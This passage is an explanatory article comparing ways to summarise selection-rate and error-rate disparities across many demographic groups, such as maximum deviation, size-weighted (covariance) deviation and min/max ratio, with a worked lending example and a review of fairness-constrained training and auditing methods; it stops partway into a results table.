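# Summarising disparities across many demographic groups in classification and ranking: largest deviations, size-weighted deviations and what each reports

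## What does a disparity report measure, and why does it need a summary number?

A disparity report compares how a decision system treats different demographic groups. An evaluator runs the system on a set of cases and computes the same rate for each group, such as the share of applicants a lender's model approves or the share of faces a recognition program misidentifies. Machine-learning researchers often call this a disaggregated evaluation. With two groups, a reader can subtract one rate from the other, but with forty or two thousand, someone has to reduce the rates to a figure that people can act on. The usual ways of doing that can give different answers about how large the disparity is and even about which group is worst off.

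An evaluator computes a rate separately for each group. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) calls this rate the base metric. A summary measure is one number, computed from all the groups' rates, that expresses how much they differ. The paper calls it a "meta-metric" because it is a metric applied to metrics.

The first step is to choose the base metric. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the positive decision, requires only a record of the decisions. An error rate also requires the correct answers, and many error rates use only part of the group. The false positive rate, for example, is the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive. If a model flags likely defaulters and 10 of a group's 100 borrowers will in fact default, the false positive rate is calculated from the other 90 borrowers, and the false negative rate (the share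 of actual defaulters whom the model misses) from those 10. A summary measure cannot correct for a poorly chosen base metric. A developer also cannot avoid the choice by requiring fairness on every metric because, as Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) explain in *FairVis*, a model cannot be fair by all the usual standards at once when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

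A gap also needs something to be a gap from. In health statistics, Keppel and colleagues define a disparity as the distance between a group and a chosen reference point, and the definition carries over to models. The reference value is often the rate for the whole population, but it can be the plain mean of the group rates or the rate of the best-served group. With the population average as the reference, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the typical definition of a fair model as

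|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G.

Here m(G) is the base metric on group G, m(·) is the same metric on everybody, and ε is a small tolerance. Several common summaries start from this list of gaps and either take the largest or average them, sometimes after weighting each gap by the size of its group.

### Why one attribute at a time is not enough

The groups may come from a single attribute, such as sex, or from several at once. People in an intersectional group share a combination of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives white women older than 60 as an example.

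The standard example of why combinations of attributes matter comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). In this toy case, a population divides evenly by race (black and white) and by sex, and the two attributes are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Its selection rate is one half for men, women, black people and white people, so separate bar charts for race and sex would show four bars of equal height. For the combinations, the selection rate is 1 for black men and white women and 0 for black women and white men.

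Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether it is accidental or intentional. It also happens with error rates. If each true label is set by a coin toss, independently of race and sex, the same classifier has equal false positive rates across races and across sexes, but its false positive rate is 1 for some combinations of race and sex and 0 for the others.

The best-known real case is the Gender Shades study by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Cabrera and colleagues report that overall accuracy was about 90%, but it was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% for darker-skinned women. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. A false negative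 here is a student who passed although the model predicted failure. The false negative rate was lower for women (0.6%) than for men (1.7%), but Black women had a rate of 3.9%, well above the 1.5% for white men. The ratio of the lowest group's rate to the highest group's was 0.40 when students were split by race (white and nonwhite) and 0.36 when they were split by sex. Across eight combinations of race and sex, where rates ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, the ratio was under 0.04. The paper's tables list no group sizes, so it is hard to tell how reliable those extremes are.

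Equalising rates by race and by sex separately does not guarantee that they are equal across combinations of the two. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns and colleagues tested this on four datasets, covering crime in US communities, bar exam results, student grades and adult incomes. They trained linear classifiers to equalise false positive rates across groups that differ in a single attribute, then searched for badly treated groups among all those that a weighted combination of the attributes can pick out. On three of the datasets, these classifiers treated such groups much worse than classifiers trained to take them into account. On the bar exam data there was little difference. The team measured everything on the training data, so the results don't show how large the effect is on new cases.

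A case resembling the gerrymandering pattern had reached an American court decades earlier. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, describes DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had been hiring white women for years. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another case against the same employer. It would not let the plaintiffs combine the two grounds, partly because it feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Statisticians now face a similar problem, because the number of groups multiplies as attributes are combined.

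### How the groups multiply

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten attributes make 1,024 groups. The number grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a European audit might need 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, excluding age, to cover three binary attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. A test set of 10,000 people would have fewer than four per group on average.

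Rates for very small groups can be extreme. *Intersecting Groups*, a guide to the Fairlearn software library for this kind of report, works through an example with 18 cases in six combined groups. Three of the groups have two members each, and recall (the share of truly positive cases that the model finds) is exactly 0 or 1 in all three. The guide strongly suggests printing the number of cases beside every rate.

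The number of groups grows again if the evaluator also keeps coarser groups, such as all women, or all Roma women whatever their nationality. Each attribute then has one extra setting, "any", and the European example comes to 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 = 14,040 groups, one of which is the whole population. Unlike the original 2,592 groups, these overlap.

Kearns and colleagues point out that nobody can demand equal rates for every conceivable subset of people, because the people a classifier got wrong are themselves a subset, with an error rate of 100%. Evaluators therefore decide beforehand which attributes may define a group. Researchers have not agreed on when to stop combining those attributes, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) criticises the whole subgroup approach for this.

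For a handful of large groups, a table or bar chart of the rates is enough, and it gives more information than any summary. Charts become harder to read as groups and models are added. Lum and colleagues plot the accuracy of three hypothetical spam classifiers for 15 age groups and 40 languages, which takes 165 bars. It is very hard to tell by eye which classifier has the smallest disparity by age, or whether a given classifier varies more by age or by language. A developer who tries different training settings may have hundreds or thousands of models to compare, rather than three.

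Software can help by selecting which groups to show. FairVis, a visual tool by Cabrera and colleagues, suggests groups on which a model may be underperforming and sorts them worst first. The toolbox *meval* (2025) ranks each group by the size of its gap and by the gap's p-value (roughly, how easily chance alone could produce it), adds the two ranks, and displays the groups with the highest combined rank. Both tools help find what is wrong with one model, but deciding whether one model has a smaller disparity than another requires a number that is comparable across models.

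The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faces this problem when it reports on face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public table with one row per algorithm, covers 50 groups formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For false matches, where an algorithm mistakes photographs of two people for the same person, the table summarises the rates instead of listing all 50. It gives the best and worst rates, the ratio between them, and several other summaries, including the worst rate divided by the mean.

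### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lender's model decides on 10,000 applicants, each of whom belongs to exactly one of five groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Deviation from 0.50 | Size-weighted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2,600 | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.010 |
| B | 3,000 | 1,560 | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 1,500 | 600 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.015 |
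| D | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.002 |
| E | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.003 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | | |

The size-weighted deviation in the last column is the group's absolute deviation from the population average multiplied by its share of the population. For group C, this is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. Six common summaries of the five selection rates follow.

| Summary measure | Calculation | Value | Groups that determine it |
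|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation from the population average | largest absolute gap from 0.50 | 0.30 | E |
| Largest size-weighted deviation | largest share × absolute gap from 0.50 | 0.015 | C |
| Max–min difference | 0.55 − 0.20 | 0.35 | D and E |
| Min/max ratio | 0.20 ÷ 0.55 | 0.36 | D and E |
| Mean absolute deviation | average absolute gap from 0.438, the unweighted mean of the five rates | 0.110 | all |
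| Variance | sum of squared gaps from 0.438, divided by 4 | 0.021 | all |

The worst-off group differs between the first two rows. It is group E under the maximum deviation, with a selection rate 30 percentage points below average, and group C under the size-weighted deviation, which places E fourth, behind A and B, whose selection rates are slightly above average. Both answers have some merit. C would need 150 more approvals to reach a selection rate of 0.50 and E would need 30, so the shortfall in C affects more people, but an individual in E has a much lower chance of approval. Kearns and colleagues include the size weight in their definition of subgroup fairness because rates for very small groups are hard to estimate.

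The max–min difference and the min/max ratio depend on D and E alone, which have 500 applicants between them. The rates of the other 9,500 people could move anywhere between 0.20 and 0.55 without altering either figure. The mean absolute deviation and the variance use all five rates, and every group counts the same whatever its size. Squaring gives large gaps more pull: E supplies 43% of the total absolute deviation and 67% of the total of the squares. (The divisor of 4, one less than the number of groups, is the usual convention for a sample variance.)

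Lum and colleagues define these last two measures around the unweighted mean of the group rates. In the example this mean is 0.438, well below the population average of 0.50, because E counts as much as A, which has fifty times as many applicants. Changing the reference from 0.50 to 0.438 reverses the order of C and D: C's deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.038, while D's rises from 0.05 to 0.112. E remains the extreme group, but its deviation shrinks from 0.30 to 0.238.

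*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead compares each group with everyone outside it. This hardly changes the gap for a small group such as E, whose gap becomes 0.303. But A makes up half the population, and its gap doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 because A is no longer part of its own reference.

An average can hide a large disparity affecting one group when there are many groups. Suppose one group has a selection rate of 0.20 and all the others have 0.50. The mean absolute deviation is 0.096 with five groups but about 0.006 with a hundred, although the disadvantaged group's selection rate is the same. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) makes the same point about the average difference over all pairs of groups, and proposes using the maximum and the variance alongside it. The maximum does not shrink in this way, but chance errors in the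 rates of small groups tend to inflate it.

*Discounting Health Grades for Disparity*, which explains a public health report card for Wisconsin, lists the reference value, the size weighting and the use of absolute or relative differences among the choices that distinguish disparity measures. If every selection rate in the example were a tenth as large, the max–min difference would drop to 0.035, but the min/max ratio would stay at 0.36. For loan approvals, one could defend either figure. Ratios are much easier to read for false matches in face recognition, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate is 3 in 100,000, and differences between groups then start with several zeros after the decimal point. CDC's *health disparity measures*, a fact sheet from the US public health agency, notes that different measures can give results that differ in size and direction.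 It names no gold standard and repeats advice from the literature to report both absolute and relative disparities.

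## How is the largest deviation from the average defined, and how can a classifier be trained to limit it?

If r(a) is the selection rate of group a and r is the selection rate of everybody, the maximum deviation is

max over all groups a of |r(a) − r|.

In the lender example, the largest deviation is 0.30, because of group E. A developer can limit this figure during training by looking for the most accurate classifier whose deviations all stay within a chosen tolerance. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this with ordinary training software, and much of the later work on multiple groups builds on its method.

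### Two inequalities per group

Demographic parity is the requirement that every group have the population's selection rate, so that r(a) = r for every a. Agarwal and colleagues split each of these equations into two inequalities,

r(a) − r ≤ c and r − r(a) ≤ c,

where c is the tolerance. The five groups in the lender example give ten inequalities, and all ten hold exactly when the maximum deviation is at most c.

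Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately for each true label. If a label of 1 means an applicant would repay the loan, each group's repayers must be approved at the same rate as repayers overall, and each group's defaulters at the same rate as defaulters overall. That makes twenty inequalities for five groups. The paper gives two reasons to prefer equalized odds over demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by judging its largest group carefully and approving everyone else at random at the same rate. Second, if some groups repay more often than others, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity.

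The method works for any rate averaged over a set of people that does not depend on the classifier. It does not cover predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group, because the classifier determines who is approved.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

The training problem is to minimise the classification error subject to all these inequalities. The usual mathematical device is to combine the error and the constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

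L = error + Σₖ λₖ (gₖ − c).

Here gₖ is the left-hand side of inequality k, and λₖ ≥ 0 is a multiplier that penalises exceeding the tolerance. The solution is the equilibrium of a two-player game. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) describes the players as a learner and an auditor. The learner picks a classifier to make L small, while the auditor picks multipliers, with a total of at most B, to make L large.

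If every constraint holds, the auditor's best reply is to set all multipliers to zero. Otherwise it is to put the whole of B on the most violated constraint. Agarwal and colleagues use this extreme reply only to check whether the game has settled. During training the auditor shifts weight gradually, by a rule called exponentiated gradient:

1. The auditor keeps a score θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
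2. The learner trains the classifier that minimises L at those multipliers.
3. The auditor measures the new classifier's rates on the training data and adds η(gₖ − c) to each score, where η is a learning rate.
4. The program averages all the classifiers and all the multipliers so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from the average.

In the first round, the two multipliers for each group are equal and cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary classifier. Suppose this classifier produces the selection rates in the lender example, the tolerance is 0.05 and η is 2. Group E's shortfall exceeds the tolerance by 0.25, so the exponential term for that constraint grows by a factor of 1.65. C's shortfall exceeds the tolerance by 0.05, so its term grows by a factor of 1.11. D's surplus equals the tolerance, so its term stays the same. The next round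 therefore puts the most weight on approving more applicants from E.

Training produces a randomised classifier. For each applicant, the program draws one of the trained classifiers at random and uses its decision, so two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. Randomising makes the error and the group rates weighted averages over the classifiers in the mixture, which makes the optimisation problem convex and allows better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

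### From multipliers to costs for each applicant

In step 2 the learner needs only a program for cost-sensitive classification, meaning one that accepts a separate cost for each possible decision on each training example. To find the costs for demographic parity, let n be the number of applicants, p(a) the share of them in group a, and h(i) = 1 if the classifier approves applicant i. Then

r(a) = (1/n) Σ h(i)/p(a), summing over the members of group a, and r = (1/n) Σ h(i), summing over everybody.

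Let λ(a) be the multiplier on "r(a) is too high" minus the multiplier on "r(a) is too low". It is negative for a group with too few approvals. Substituting the two rates into the constraint part of L gives

Σₐ λ(a) [r(a) − r] = (1/n) Σᵢ h(i) [λ(aᵢ)/p(aᵢ) − Λ],

where aᵢ is applicant i's group and Λ is the sum of all the λ(a). The tolerance terms do not depend on the classifier, so the learner can ignore them. A wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0, as usual, but approving an applicant from group a now costs an extra λ(a)/p(a) − Λ.

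The multiplier is divided by the group's share of applicants, so the same multiplier has a much larger effect on a small group. Suppose λ(E) = −0.005 and every other multiplier is zero. E has 1% of the applicants, so the cost of approving one of them changes by −0.5 + 0.005 = −0.495. The cost of approving anyone else rises by 0.005. Wrongly approving a defaulter from E now costs about half as much as before, and wrongly rejecting a repayer from E costs about one and a half times as much. If the same multiplier were instead on group A, which has half the applicants, the cost of approving each member of A would change by only −0.005.

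Most training software takes labels and weights rather than pairs of costs, so the lower-cost decision becomes the label and the difference between the two costs becomes the weight. Once λ(E) falls below about −0.0101, approval has the lower cost for every member of E, and the learner trains on data in which all 100 members are labelled "approve". Under equalized odds, the divisor is smaller still, because it is the share of people who both belong to the group and have the true label in question.

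### What the method guarantees

For demographic parity with G groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the loop stops within 16B² log(2G + 1)/ν² rounds. Because this limit depends on G only through a logarithm, going from 5 groups to the 2,592 of the European audit in the previous section multiplies it by about 3.6. B and ν can matter more. For the optimisation error to shrink as fast as the sampling error, B has to grow and ν has to shrink with the sample size, and for most types of classifier the limit then grows with the square of the number of training examples.

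The fairness guarantee is weaker for small groups. On new cases, a group's deviation can exceed the tolerance. For most types of classifier, the possible excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n(a), where n(a) is the number of training examples from that group. More data from other groups barely helps. If the lender's 10,000 applicants were the training set, the possible excess for E, with 100 members, would be about seven times that for A, with 5,000.

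The theory also adds slack to each tolerance to allow for sampling error, equal to a constant times (1/√n(a) + 1/√n). For E, the sum in parentheses is 0.11. The constant is at least 2.8 at any confidence level, so the slack for E would be more than 0.30, and a classifier that left E's selection rate at 0.20 would already satisfy the constraint. In the experiments, the team instead used the same tolerance for every group, with values from 0.001 to 0.1. This does constrain the classifier on small groups, but for a group of E's size the theorem no longer guarantees that the result will hold on new applicants.

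### How well it worked

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using 75% of each for training and 25% for testing.

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | two by gender; four by gender and race in a second version |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | white and black defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | white and black students |
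| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | two by gender |

They compared it with three existing methods. Reweighting, by Kamiran and Calders, gives training examples different weights so that group and label are no longer statistically related. Relabelling, also by Kamiran and Calders, changes the labels of examples near the decision boundary and retrains. It works only with two groups, so they left it out of the four-group version of Adult. Post-processing, by Hardt and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts its scores. It requires each person's group when making a decision, while the other methods require it only in training.

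The measure of unfairness was the largest deviation on the test data, taken over groups for demographic parity and over groups and true labels for equalized odds. The new method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing reduced disparities to a level indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more classification errors than the new method did at a similar disparity. Reweighting often left substantial disparities, and relabelling frequently produced classifiers that were both less accurate and less fair than an available alternative. On most of the datasets, nearly all the methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The relative increase in error was largest on the Dutch census data.

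These results are good evidence for two groups, but only one case has more than two, and its four groups come from a large dataset. With two groups, the maximum deviation also understates the gap between them. It equals the gap multiplied by the larger group's share, so a reported 0.05 means a gap of 0.10 when the groups are equal in size.

The team also tried grid search, a simpler alternative that avoids the randomised classifier. The developer trains one classifier for each of many settings of the multipliers and keeps the best. For demographic parity, the extra penalties, weighted by group share, always add up to zero, so with two groups there is only one number to search over. Grid search performed about as well as the full method on the test data. But each further group adds a dimension. The four-group version of Adult needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized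 odds. With 20 values per dimension, that would mean training 8,000 classifiers for demographic parity and 64 million for equalized odds.

### Average, mean, or best against worst

Deviations can also be measured from the unweighted mean of the group rates instead of the population average. E's deviation is then 0.238 instead of 0.30, because E's own rate makes up a fifth of that mean. Another option is to use no reference value and take the difference or ratio between the rates of the best and worst groups. Fairlearn offers the largest deviation from the overall rate but uses the max–min difference by default.

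The next table shows how four measures respond to changes that leave every applicant's chance of approval alone.

| Measure | Original example | A and C swap sizes | A split into ten equal groups | Rejections counted instead of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation from the population average | 0.30 | 0.258 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum deviation from the unweighted mean | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
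| Max–min difference | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Min/max ratio | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Deviation from the population average depends on who applies. If C were the large group, the average would fall to 0.458 and E would be closer to it. This makes it awkward to compare two lenders with different customers. Deviation from the unweighted mean depends on how finely the evaluator divides the population, which seems worse to me as a default because the evaluator controls it. Neither change affects the max–min difference, but that measure ignores every group between the extremes.

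When the groups together make up the population, the max–min difference is always between one and two times the maximum deviation from the population average. Let H be the highest group rate, W the lowest and D the maximum deviation. The population rate r is a weighted average of the group rates, so it lies between W and H. No group can then be further from r than H − W, so D ≤ H − W. The upper bound follows from writing H − W as (H − r) + (r − W). Each bracket is one group's deviation and so is at most D, which gives H − W ≤ 2D. In the example, the max–min difference of 0.35 lies between D = 0.30 and 2D = 0.60.

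The ratio is close to two when the average falls midway between the extremes, and close to one when nearly everybody belongs to groups near one extreme. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes that when developers use the grid search, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the bound they enter. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the related fact that all pairs of groups are within δ of each other exactly when some central value lies within δ/2 of every group. In the example, that value is 0.375, which is 0.175 from both D and E.

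The min/max ratio is not related to the maximum deviation in this way. Ghosh and colleagues propose it as a worst-case measure for any base metric, in keeping with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of distributive justice. For selection rates, it is the ratio that the American four-fifths rule compares with 80%. For a classifier with more than two possible outputs, they compute the ratio for each output and report the lowest. They acknowledge that their groups do not allow partial membership, such as that of a multiracial person, and that ages must be grouped into bands.

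Another weakness of the ratio is that it changes when the evaluator counts rejections instead of approvals, as the last column of the table shows. The change can be very large when the rates are close to 0 or 1. In the bar exam study by Ghosh and colleagues, the ratio of false negative rates across the eight groups was 0.036. The same predictions give true positive rates (the share of passing students whom the model predicted would pass) between 93.5% and 99.8%, a ratio of 0.94. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 6.3 percentage points for both measures. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, avoid the ambiguity by dividing each group's rate by the population's, doing the same for the opposite outcome, and keeping the lowest result. For the lender, this is 0.40, from E's approvals.

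### Several attributes at once

When people have several attributes, a developer has to decide which groups get constraints. With M yes-or-no attributes, treating each one separately gives 2M groups, compared with 2ᴹ full combinations. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, prove that limiting the deviation of every full combination also limits it for the coarser groups. For example, the selection rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for the combinations that include women, so if each of those is within 0.05 of the population rate, the average is too. Limiting the deviation of the coarser groups does not limit it for every combination, as the gerrymandering example showed. But constraints on single attributes are easier to enforce, because the statistical error in their guarantee depends on the size of the smallest constrained group.

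Their algorithm includes the reductions method as a special case and extends it to overlapping groups. A faster version estimates each person's outcome probabilities once and then adjusts only the decision rule, instead of training a new classifier in every round. On the Adult dataset, with constraints on each attribute separately, this cut the average training time from 213 seconds to 10.5. The faster version seemed to break the constraints more often on test data, perhaps because of errors in the estimated probabilities.

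Other researchers have asked what the best possible classifier would look like if the developer knew the true probabilities. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal classifier. Yang, Huang and Chang derive it for a limit on the maximum deviation, with groups formed from several attributes. If the classifier may use group membership, the answer is a separate cut-off for each group. For demographic parity, in the notation above, the lender should approve an applicant from group a when the probability of repayment exceeds

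½ + ½ [λ(a)/p(a) − Λ].

The bracketed term is the same extra cost as before. With λ(E) = −0.005, the cut-off is about 0.25 for E and just over 0.50 for everyone else. If the classifier is not allowed to use group membership, the rule weights each group's correction by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group. An applicant with an estimated 30% chance of belonging to E would face a cut-off of about 0.43.

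The theorem establishes that suitable multipliers exist, but finding them is a separate step. Yang, Huang and Chang used grid search in their experiments on Adult and COMPAS, with gender and race as binary attributes. Grid search becomes impractical with many groups. They describe it as giving a rough estimate and point to optimisation methods that find the multipliers more accurately. Their algorithms gave better trade-offs than the reductions method in most cases, especially when the classifier could not use group membership. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives a corresponding rule for more than two labels, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the optimal rule to estimate the best achievable trade-off from data that record probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

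Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the game to multiple labels and several fairness definitions. On ten datasets, they report fairness improvements of up to 92%. However, limiting several measures together can lower accuracy substantially. Jiang and Dobriban tested this on ACSIncome, a dataset on American incomes, using five groups. An ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 79% and a max–min difference in selection rates of 0.25. An existing method that limited only this difference reduced it to 0.06, with an accuracy of 78%. When the team limited four measures to 0.05 each, accuracy fell to 69%. A benchmark that chose its adjustments using the test data did no better, so the loss came from the constraints and not from a poor algorithm. The gap in a fifth measure, the share of rejected people who should have been accepted, rose from 0.08 to 0.23 because nothing limited it.

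With hundreds of groups, the main difficulty is making the constraints hold on new data. In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high crime. They defined 535 overlapping groups of communities by the size of their Black, Hispanic and Asian populations, and required each group's error rate to be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. They trained a neural network to compute a multiplier from each group's definition, rather than storing 535 separate multipliers, so that similar groups could share information. With the largest network, at least 95% of the constraints held on the training data. On the test data, the violation at the 95th percentile was 5 percentage points and the overall error rate was 21%, compared with 9 points and 15% for a classifier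 trained without constraints. Kearns and colleagues extended the game to exponentially many groups by weighting each deviation by group size. Their algorithm did about as well on the same task, with a violation of 4 points and an error rate of 22%.

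## What changes when each deviation is weighted by the size of the group?

In the lender example, the maximum deviation picks out group E and the size-weighted deviation picks out group C. Kearns and colleagues built their definition of subgroup fairness on the size-weighted version. They fix a class of groups, which may be very large, and call a classifier γ-fair if

s(g) × |r(g) − r| ≤ γ for every group g in the class.

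Here s(g) is the group's share of the population, r(g) is its selection rate, and r is the selection rate for the whole population. If γ is 0.01, the lender's model fails because group C scores 0.015. Group A is exactly at the limit, and group E is well below it at 0.003. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of the population who both belong to the group and are truly negative. The class of groups might contain every combination of attribute values, or every group defined by comparing a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold.

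### The weighted deviation is a covariance

The product s(g) × r(g) is the share of the population who belong to g and are approved. Therefore

s(g) × [r(g) − r] = P(in g and approved) − P(in g) × P(approved).

The right-hand side is the covariance between two yes-or-no variables, group membership and approval. It is zero when they are independent, so *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes the measure as an independence gap. For group E, the covariance is 0.002 − 0.01 × 0.50 = −0.003.

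The population rate is itself a weighted average of the group's rate and the rate of everyone else, r(rest). Substituting that average for r gives

s(g) × |r(g) − r| = s(g) × [1 − s(g)] × |r(g) − r(rest)|.

Swapping the group and the rest doesn't change the right-hand side, so a group and its complement always have the same score. E scores 0.003, and so do the 9,900 applicants outside E, whose selection rate is only 0.003 above average.

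The formula also limits how high a score can go. Two rates differ by at most 1, so no score can exceed s(g) × [1 − s(g)]. This maximum is 0.25 for a group that makes up half the population but only 0.0099 for a group of 1%, such as E, so a limit of γ = 0.01 gives E no protection. To reach even 0.0099, the lender would have to approve all of E and nobody else, or reject all of E and approve everyone else. If the lender rejected all 100 members of E and changed nothing else, E's score would rise from 0.003 to about 0.005.

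Rare decisions limit the size-weighted deviation just as small groups do, because covariance is symmetric in group membership and decision. If a lender approves 2% of applicants, no group's size-weighted deviation can exceed 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A value of γ that is strict for one lender may therefore place no limit on another.

Covariances also add when groups are merged. C and E together have 1,600 applicants and 620 approvals, and their joint score is 0.015 + 0.003 = 0.018, higher than either group's own. An unweighted deviation cannot grow this way, because the rate of a merged group lies between the rates of its parts. A size-weighted audit therefore tends to flag broad groups, and it has to include both coarse and fine groups.

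### Why the weight makes estimation easier

Kearns and colleagues chose to weight each deviation by group size for statistical reasons. An auditor working from a sample must be allowed to ignore very small groups and tolerate small deviations in larger ones, and the single parameter γ controls both.

The covariance formula shows what the auditor gains. Each probability in it is a share of the whole population, so all 10,000 applicants help to estimate it, even for a group of 100. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the scores in a sample of m people are close to the true scores for every group and every classifier simultaneously. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

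√[(d₁ + d₂)/m],

where d₁ and d₂ are the VC dimensions of the class of classifiers and the class of groups. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is: it is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. For linear rules on 18 attributes it is 19, although such rules can define an enormous number of groups. The sample has to grow with the complexity of the class, which is much slower than growing with the number of groups.

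This guarantee is weaker for small groups, because the same absolute error applies to every score. If the error is 0.01, the auditor learns nothing from the theorem about a group of 1%, whose score is below 0.01 whatever its deviation. To know E's deviation to within 5 percentage points, the auditor must know its score to within 0.0005.

Weighting also overcorrects for noise. In the lender example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the unweighted deviation is about 0.040 for E and 0.005 for A. After weighting, it is 0.0004 for E and 0.0025 for A. E, the smallest group, now has the most precise score, mainly because its small weight allows the score to vary very little.

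### Finding the worst group

An auditor can check five groups one at a time, but combining many attributes produces too many groups for this, so the auditor has to search for the worst group without listing them all. Kearns and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a well-known problem in learning theory.

Suppose someone tries to guess the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone, by predicting "approved" for members of some group g and "rejected" for everyone else. When half of all applicants are approved, the accuracy of this guess is exactly

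½ + 2 × (covariance between membership and approval).

Predicting approval for everyone outside C and E is right for 5,360 of the 10,000 applicants, a fraction of ½ + 2 × 0.018. So the group with the largest score is the one whose membership rule, or its opposite, best predicts the decisions. Agnostic learning means finding the best rule in a class when no rule in it is perfect. Weak agnostic learning only requires the learner to beat a coin toss by some margin whenever the best rule does.

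The equivalence implies that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem on every dataset, even when the groups are simple conjunctions such as "female and over 60" or linear rules. But ordinary learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and a method that predicts the decisions well on a particular dataset can also audit them there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for this. Such an auditor can prove that a model is unfair by finding a group the model treats unfairly, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

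### The learner and the auditor with very many groups

The reductions method described in the previous section keeps a multiplier for every constraint, which is impractical with millions of groups. Kearns and colleagues keep the game between a learner and an auditor but have the auditor return only one group per round. The first of their two algorithms adds random noise to the learner's costs and provably finishes in a polynomial number of rounds. However, for 1,994 examples, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 66 billion rounds.

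For their experiments they used a simpler procedure called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves:

1. The learner trains the classifier that minimises its error plus the average of the penalties imposed so far.
2. The auditor looks at the mixture of all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest score. If that score exceeds γ, the auditor puts the whole penalty, C, on that group. Otherwise it imposes none.
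3. After the last round, the program outputs the mixture as a randomised classifier.

Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge eventually, but the theory gives no useful limit on how long it takes. The guarantee also assumes that both players find their best moves, which regression cannot ensure. The team set C to 10, a value that does not come from the theory. With this value, their theorem allows the final score to exceed γ by about 1/C = 0.1, which is several times larger than any γ they tried. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

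### Results on four datasets

In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues limited the size-weighted deviation in false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on the protected attributes can define. They randomly removed examples from two of the datasets to balance the labels.

| Dataset | Examples | Protected attributes | Error of always predicting the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
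| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Student | 396 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | 0.50 |

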